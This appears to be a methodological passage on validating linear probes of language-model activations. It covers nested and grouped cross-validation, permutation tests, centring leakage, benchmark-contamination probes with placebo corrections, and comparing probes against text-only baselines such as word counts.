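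The true error was 50%. The best cross-validated error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier, and on 38% for another, a support vector machine with two tuned parameters. Guessing 40 labels by independent coin tosses would give an error below 30% only about 0.3% of the time. Varma and Simon had selected the support vector machine's features correctly, inside each training fold, so the optimism came from the tuning.

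Cawley and Talbot (2010) describe the problem as overfitting the selection criterion. The best setting's score is partly due to chance, as is the best layer's.

Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removes nearly all of the bias. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that Stone had already defined the procedure, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

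For a linear probe with one penalty, the bias is usually much smaller, because neighbouring values of C give nearly the same predictions. If a researcher tried 20 values of C on the running example, and the errors for those values had a correlation of 0.95, the top-1 accuracy at the best value would be only about 0.8 points too high, by the formula for the best layer. In the seizure task, C was not chosen by nested cross-validation, but the AUROC was 0.793 at C = 0.1, 1 and 10, so tuning C could not have raised it much.

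Jedryszek and colleagues avoided the choice by fixing C at 1 for all probes. But they used the test rows to choose the score threshold above which a probe predicts "yes". They reported the best result over a fixed set of thresholds and advise readers to treat it as a measure of ranking rather than the performance of a finished classifier.

### Why the inner folds need groups too

If the outer folds keep items together but the inner folds do not, the final score is still valid, because no test label has influenced the probe. However, the inner scores lead to the wrong choice of penalty.

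Suppose a probe recognises people's voices under a weak penalty but relies on signs of disease under a strong one. The AUROCs might be as follows.

| Penalty | Inner folds split by recording | Inner folds split by person | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the researcher splits the inner folds by recording, they pick the weak penalty and report 0.60, although the same data could have given 0.75. With four-option questions, the inner folds may instead favour a penalty that is too strong, because a row-level split makes a probe that recognises questions score below chance.

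Datta and Miranda Soberanis tuned their penalty by three-fold cross-validation inside each training fold, but do not say whether they kept each person's recordings in a single inner fold. If they didn't, part of the fall from 0.892 to 0.693 may come from a badly chosen penalty. Zare reports a similar flaw in one of the comparison models, a small neural network for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its stopping point was chosen using a random sample of epochs from the training data, so the same people could be in both the sample and the remaining training data.

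In *RAE-PPG*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) handled both levels correctly for probes on optical pulse recordings. They chose the penalty by grouped four-fold cross-validation within the training data, fitting a new scaler in each fold. They then refitted the scaler on all the training data before scoring the held-out people.

### The order of fitting for 500 questions

The pseudocode below applies these rules to the running example. The feature step, which can be PCA or feature selection using the labels, is optional.

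```
outer = 5 fixed folds of 100 questions, 4 rows per question

score(labels):
    for each outer fold:
        test  = rows of its 100 questions
        train = rows of the other 400 questions
        inner = 5 folds of 80 questions, from train only

        for each C in the grid:
            for each inner fold:
                fit scaler, feature step and probe
                    on the other 320 questions
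                score the 80 questions left out
        best_C = C with the highest mean inner score

        refit scaler, feature step and probe
            on all 400 training questions, with best_C
        score the test rows once
    return the mean of the 5 test scores

real = score(true labels)
repeat m times:
    in each question, move the "correct" label
        to a random candidate
    shuffled = score(new labels)
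b = number of shuffled scores >= real
p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
```

The scoring function gets its labels only through its argument, so in a shuffled run every step that uses labels uses the shuffled ones. The outer folds stay the same for all shuffles. With seven values of C, each call trains 180 probes (35 inner ones and a final one in each of five outer folds), so one call with the real labels and 200 with shuffled labels train 36,180 in total.

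### What the software does by default

Scikit-learn's pipelines combine the scaler, the feature step and the probe into one object, which the library's cross-validation functions refit on every training fold. Moscovich and Rosset also name equivalents in R and Apache Spark. The user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used package for support vector machines, instead recommended scaling the full dataset before splitting it.

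Putting feature selection inside the pipeline also makes scikit-learn's permutation test repeat the selection for every shuffle. If the researcher selects the features before running the test, the test shuffles the labels only after the selection and doesn't detect the leak.

Pipelines do not handle the groups, though. When a researcher puts a grid search inside a grouped cross-validation, scikit-learn passes the group identifiers to the outer splitter but not automatically to the search. If the search is given only a number of folds, it ignores the groups without warning. If it is given a grouped splitter, it stops with an error, which is better. The researcher can pass the identifiers to the search separately or write the outer loop by hand, as in the pseudocode.

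Researchers often shuffle the rows and repeat cross-validation to find out how much a score depends on the folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling doesn't change the folds with scikit-learn's GroupKFold, which by default assigns groups to folds by size rather than row order. Ten shuffles of the voice data gave ten identical partitions. A researcher who didn't notice would report almost no variation between repeats and wrongly conclude that the score barely depends on the folds.

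The voice result depended strongly on the partition. Many people had the same number of recordings, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 depending on how the computer ordered these ties. In the running example, all 500 questions have four rows, so the whole partition depends on how ties are ordered.

The audit used StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling turned on, which gave ten different partitions. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold*, GroupKFold has also been able to shuffle groups since version 1.6, but does not do so by default. A fixed partition is an advantage in a permutation test, where only the labels should change between runs.

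Even with different partitions, repeats add less information than their number suggests, because the training sets overlap. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which estimates the variance of the mean of J fold scores as

σ² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

where σ² is the variance of the fold scores. Ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation give 50 scores, and each test fold is a quarter the size of its training set. The factor is 1/50 + 1/4, or 0.27, compared with 0.02 for independent scores, so the standard error is 3.7 times as large. More repeats shrink only the first term.

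### Centring activations within an item

Some researchers subtract each question's average activation from all its candidates before training a probe. They do this to remove whatever the candidates share, such as the topic of the question, and leave their differences. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a post by mishajw, compares probes with and without this step on 18 datasets, using Llama-2-13b-chat.

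Centring helped most when the method did not use labels. A probe that takes the direction of greatest variation did much better after centring, presumably because the greatest variation in the raw activations is between questions. Centring made less difference for logistic regression, and none for a probe that uses the difference between the average true and average false activation, because each question contributed one true and one false answer and the part they share cancels.

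Centring is legitimate if the whole item is in one fold, because the average then uses no labels and no activations from other folds. It also does not change which candidate a given probe picks at test time, because subtracting the average h̄ lowers all four scores by the same amount, w·h̄.

Centring the activations within each question can produce a perfect score from noise after a row-level split. The four centred activations of a question add up to zero, so the held-out one equals minus the sum of the other three. Suppose one candidate per question is held out, and a linear probe without an intercept gives every training row a score equal to its label. If the held-out candidate is correct, the other three have labels of −1, −1 and −1, so its score is +3. If it is wrong, they have labels of +1, −1 and −1, so its score is +1. Every correct candidate therefore scores above every wrong one,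 and the AUROC is 1. Without centring, a probe that identified the questions would score far below chance on the same split.

With two candidates, centring makes each row the negative of the other, as in the preference data where Kirin's second probe reached 84.5% under a faulty split.

Centring also changes what a result can show. A probe that needs the average of all four candidates can show that the model distinguishes the right answer from the alternatives, but not that the model represents the truth of a single statement, which has no alternatives to average. If all rows of an item share a label, centring removes the signal. In the voice data, it would give every person the same average and erase the average difference between patients and controls.

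For the EEG seizure task, Zare rescaled every epoch using its own mean and standard deviation. This cannot leak, because it uses only one row, but it removes the signal's amplitude, which can be high during seizures. Zare therefore could not test whether amplitude alone would have matched REVE. For an EEG task that separates wake from sleep, Zare rescaled each epoch using all of that person's accepted epochs. That is acceptable for analysing a complete night, but a device that classifies sleep as it happens would not yet have the rest of the recording.

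## Benchmark contamination: a probe that needed more than shuffled labels

Probes for benchmark contamination have the same kind of confound as Zare's two EEG datasets, because the classes differ in more than the property of interest. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a language model's training data, which may let the model answer from memory. Few developers publish that data, so some researchers train a probe on the model's activations to separate texts that were probably in the training data from texts that were not.

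Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early probe of this kind in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*. They took texts newer than the model, fine-tuned the model on a random half of them, and trained a linear probe to tell the two halves apart. They then applied the probe to the original model. Because the halves were random, the training labels had no connection to topic or style, but the test sets were split by date. In one, the seen texts were abstracts from a public training corpus and the unseen texts were abstracts from 2024. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer using a fifth of the test data, which favours layers where the probe happens to track the date.

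In *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, Florian Braun examined what a contamination probe has to beat and found a serious flaw in the proposed test. There is no sign of peer review so far.

### Sets that differ by date, topic and file format

A classifier can often tell seen texts from unseen ones without any access to the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this on eight published datasets. In WikiMIA, the seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the unseen ones are about events from 2023 onward. A classifier that only counts words caught 94.7% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published method with access to a model caught 43.2%.

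Matching the sets afterwards is difficult. Another dataset contains books from Project Gutenberg, all first published between 1850 and 1910, and counts a book as seen if the site had added it before February 2019. The site had meanwhile changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Using small differences like this, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the seen books at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the best method that used a model.

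Grouped folds remove only part of the difference. On a third dataset of book excerpts, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.914. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's excerpts on the same side of the split, it still scored 0.803, because the unseen books were all recent.

Shuffled labels do not help either, because a shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and the date. On WikiMIA, Braun's own classifier, which had no access to the model, had a balanced accuracy of about 0.855. With 394 texts in each set, shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so this classifier would get the lowest possible p-value in a permutation test. Rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct, because the labels do depend on the texts, but that dependence existed before anyone trained a model.

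### Exchangeable item sets

Two sets of items are exchangeable if nothing about the texts themselves indicates which set an item belongs to. The label shuffle then answers the intended question, because any link between the labels and the activations must come from training. Braun describes three ways to get such sets:

- Divide one pool of items at random before training, and put only one part into the training data.
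- Commission new items that match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, is a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems written to mirror the benchmark GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.
- Use a corpus with an official held-out part, such as the Pile, and compare training texts with held-out texts from the same source.

The first is the safest, because the shuffle imitates the way the labels actually arose. In the other two, exchangeability is an assumption, and the researcher can check it with a classifier that never uses the model under test. Braun trained one on character sequences, simple counts such as text length and the share of digits, the averaged word vectors that enter the network, and the probabilities that an independent model gives the text. (The word vectors come from the tested model, but they reflect none of its processing of the text.)

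| Comparison | Balanced accuracy of the surface classifier |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA, divided by date | 0.855–0.856 |
| The Pile, training against held-out texts | 0.490–0.521 |
| PIQA questions, divided at random before training | 0.508–0.515 |

Under Braun's protocol, no probe result on WikiMIA leads to a conclusion about contamination. On the Pile, the full test found no contamination signal in two small models, with p-values between 0.94 and 1.00. This was expected because the models had been trained on each text about once.

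The researcher also has to record the activations before the model reads the answer. If a contaminated model gets more of the seen questions right, a probe placed after the answer can separate seen from unseen questions just by detecting correct answers, which adds nothing to the benchmark scores.

### From a surface baseline to a contrast across layers

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and testing whether the difference is positive can give far too many false alarms. Braun tried this on simulated activations with 96 dimensions, in which the two sets differed on the surface but the model had memorised nothing. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in about 5% of such simulations. This one did so in 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400, and 98.8% with 1,200.

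The surface classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 with 96 features to 0.570 with 1,200, because it overfits more when it has more features and the same number of items. The probe's apparent advantage therefore depended on how many surface features the researcher had listed. A longer list made false alarms more likely, even though it looks more careful.

Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies Aₗ at each layer l, with weights wₗ that add up to zero:

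Σₗ wₗ(Aₗ − S) = Σₗ wₗAₗ

The surface classifier's accuracy S is the same for every layer, so it cancels in the contrast. Suppose the probe's accuracies at an early, a middle and a late layer are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. The contrast is then 0.10 for any value of S. A positive contrast means the two sets become easier to tell apart deeper in the network, where Braun expected stronger signs of memorisation.

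Surface differences can also become easier to detect with depth. When Braun made them grow by 50% from the first layer to the last, the contrast gave false alarms in 71.7% of simulations. When they faded with depth, the test lost its power to detect real memorisation. In real networks, accuracy on surface differences alone varied by 13 to 29 points between layers on WikiMIA.

So the protocol estimates this profile and subtracts it. It divides the reference items, which the model has not seen, into two groups by some surface feature, and trains the same probes to tell the groups apart. Memorisation can play no part in this placebo comparison. If Pₗ is the placebo accuracy at layer l, the corrected statistic is

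T = Σₗ wₗ(Aₗ − Pₗ)

Both comparisons need the same number of items, because accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Braun therefore requires twice as many reference items as suspect ones. In one simulation, unequal sizes raised the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

### Refitting the probe for every shuffle

Next, the researcher needs to know how much the contrast varies by chance. One option is an item bootstrap, which resamples the items but keeps the trained probes. This captures variation from the choice of test items but not from the choice of training items. Across several simulated conditions without memorisation, the bootstrap rejected the true null hypothesis in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases. A permutation test that retrained the probes for every shuffle rejected it in 2.0% to 2.5%.

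The gap is in the expected direction, but the evidence for its size is thin. Braun gives 40 to 60 simulated datasets per condition, and with 60, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.8 points. (Some published rates, such as 3.0%, cannot arise from so few datasets, so certain conditions must have had more.)

Retraining is fast here because Braun's ridge regression allows the fixed-matrix shortcut mentioned earlier. With 1,000 items per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after about 7 seconds of preparation. Fitting every probe from scratch would have taken nearly two hours.

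### The correction varied more than the null

The decisive trial used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, to the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The training data contained each of the added items 7 times for one version and 50 times for another. Braun tested both versions, once with the complete items and once with the questions alone.

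| Exposures and text | T | p, correction held fixed | Spread of the correction ÷ spread of the null | p, correction allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, complete item | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50, question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7, complete item | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7, question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The third row's result made little sense as a detection, even though its p-value would still be 0.03 after multiplying by four for the four tests. The signal appeared after 7 exposures but not after 50, and T changed sign on the same items when the probe read only the question. The contrast in that row was also not significant without the placebo correction.

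The significance therefore came from the correction, which was an estimate that depended on a random division of the reference items. Braun repeated the estimation with eight random seeds, and in every row the correction varied more than the shuffled contrasts did. The permutation test had shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, but it had treated the placebo profile as a known constant.

The size of the error follows from adding variances. Call the standard deviation of the shuffled contrasts σ₀ and that of the correction rσ₀. If the two errors are independent, T has a standard deviation of

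σ₀ × √(1 + r²)

For r = 1.31, the correct standard deviation is 1.65σ₀. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a T 2.43σ₀ above zero, which is only 1.48 correct standard deviations. For a normal distribution, that gives p = 0.07. Braun added random noise of the measured size to each shuffled contrast and got 0.0745. The formula also comes within about 0.01 of the other three corrected values.

With r between 1.30 and 1.56, a test that holds the correction fixed would give false alarms 16% to 19% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. If the four tests were independent, at least one p-value as low as 0.0075 would appear in about a quarter of such studies even without contamination.

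The corrected p-value is uncertain too. A standard deviation estimated from eight seeds has a relative error of about 27%, so p could be from about 0.04 to 0.10. The two errors may also be correlated, because both comparisons use the same reference items. Braun treats the result as unresolved. The model had certainly trained on the items, but none of the four tests establishes contamination, so the method may be too insensitive.

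Braun's simulations had not revealed the problem because they divided the reference items by the same feature that made the simulated texts differ. Nobody knows that feature for real texts, so the researcher has to use a stand-in such as length. When Braun made the stand-in worse in simulation, the spread of the correction grew about twentyfold.

Rerunning every step that uses the labels, as in the earlier permutation tests, would not have exposed this error. The placebo division does not depend on which items are suspect, so shuffling the labels leaves it unchanged. More generally, anything estimated from data and used in the test statistic has to vary within the null distribution. In Braun's protocol, that means drawing a new placebo division for each shuffled contrast, or adding its measured variance afterwards. Averaging the placebo profile over many divisions would also reduce this source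 of error, though not to zero, because all the divisions use the same limited set of items.

### Ten emotions and the words people use for them

Researchers who study contamination can sometimes divide the items at random, but nobody can randomly assign an emotion to a text. Sad texts contain different words from grateful ones, so studies of emotion probes have to rely more on the comparison with surface text.

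The ten-emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* illustrates this. Its score fell to 10.6% when its training labels were shuffled. The data were 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, 400 per emotion, and the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained on 80% of the texts, chose the layer by cross-validation within that 80%, and tested every method on the remaining 800 texts.

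| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the word vectors that enter the network | 54.5% |
| Word frequencies, without the model | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The word-frequency method, TF-IDF, counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. A logistic regression on these weighted counts scored 44.6 points above chance, compared with 53.6 for the best probe. Word frequencies alone were therefore enough to get 83% of the probe's advantage over chance, which the shuffled-label baseline does not show.

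The remaining 9-point gap is probably not due to chance. With 800 test texts, the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the methods' errors are independent, and less if both tend to fail on the same texts. The gap also can't be explained just by the probe treating synonyms as similar, which word counts can't do. The network's input embeddings already place related words near each other, and a probe on them did no better than word counts.

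The gain varied across emotions. When the researchers trained separate classifiers for pairs of emotions, the probe beat word counts by 10.5 points at telling furious from grateful and by 3.7 points at telling angry from furious, but it was 1.1 points worse at telling afraid from terrified. Given that last result, it would be too strong to claim that the model distinguishes all ten emotions.

### Choosing a text baseline

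Any probe looks good next to a weak text classifier, so researchers should try several classifiers and keep the best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a good way to do this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The classifiers use single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or only the prompt's length, and are evaluated on the same folds as the probe. Character sequences worked best and became the baseline.

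The baseline also needs enough labels. A probe starts from activations shaped by the model's whole training, whereas a word-count classifier must learn what each word implies from the labelled texts alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier's AUROC for detecting toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. If a probe beats a text baseline trained on a few hundred rows, part of its lead may disappear with more labels.

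Text baselines are often strong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 for detecting sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) from word counts in two sets of responses from the model Gemma. Probes on Gemma's activations scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a classifier using word counts sorted exam-style questions into six levels of difficulty with 73% accuracy, against 16.7% by chance.

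*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the best text classifier and always guessing the most common class. The paper reports the difference in percentage points. This rule is much stricter than beating shuffled labels, but it uses the probe's peak score over the layers, which is too high unless the researcher chose the layer on other data. Braun's simulations also show that a text classifier can score lower just because it has more features, so a positive difference does not replace a significance test.

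A different approach is to build test items whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 deceptive requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for two classifiers, one trained on word sequences and the other on sentence embeddings. Sentence embeddings are vectors from a separate model that summarise a text. They are a harder baseline to beat than word counts alone because they also reflect some of the meaning, so they help separate what the tested model computes from what any competent language model could extract from the same text.

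### Measuring what the activations add

Subtracting a baseline score can also hide information in the activations. Suppose a simple classifier trained on word counts identifies the emotion in 55 of 100 texts. A probe trained on the activations identifies it in only 40, but 20 of those are texts the word-count classifier gets wrong. The difference is −15 points, even though the activations contain information that the simple classifier didn't get from the words.

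Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed training one probe on the baseline features alone and another on the baseline features and the activations together. The gain from adding the activations is

score(baseline + activations) − score(baseline)

In the example, a combined probe that always used the right source for each text would get 75 texts right, a gain of 20 points. A real probe would gain less, and with few rows, the thousands of extra dimensions might even cause overfitting that lowers its score.

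The method also bears on Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer beat the second at predicting parts of speech only because it makes the word itself easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline and measured the gain in bits. On a coarse set of tags, the first layer led by 0.20 to 0.16 with plain subtraction and by 0.22 to 0.20 with the combined probe. About half of the gap came from information that the word vectors already contained, but the first layer still led.
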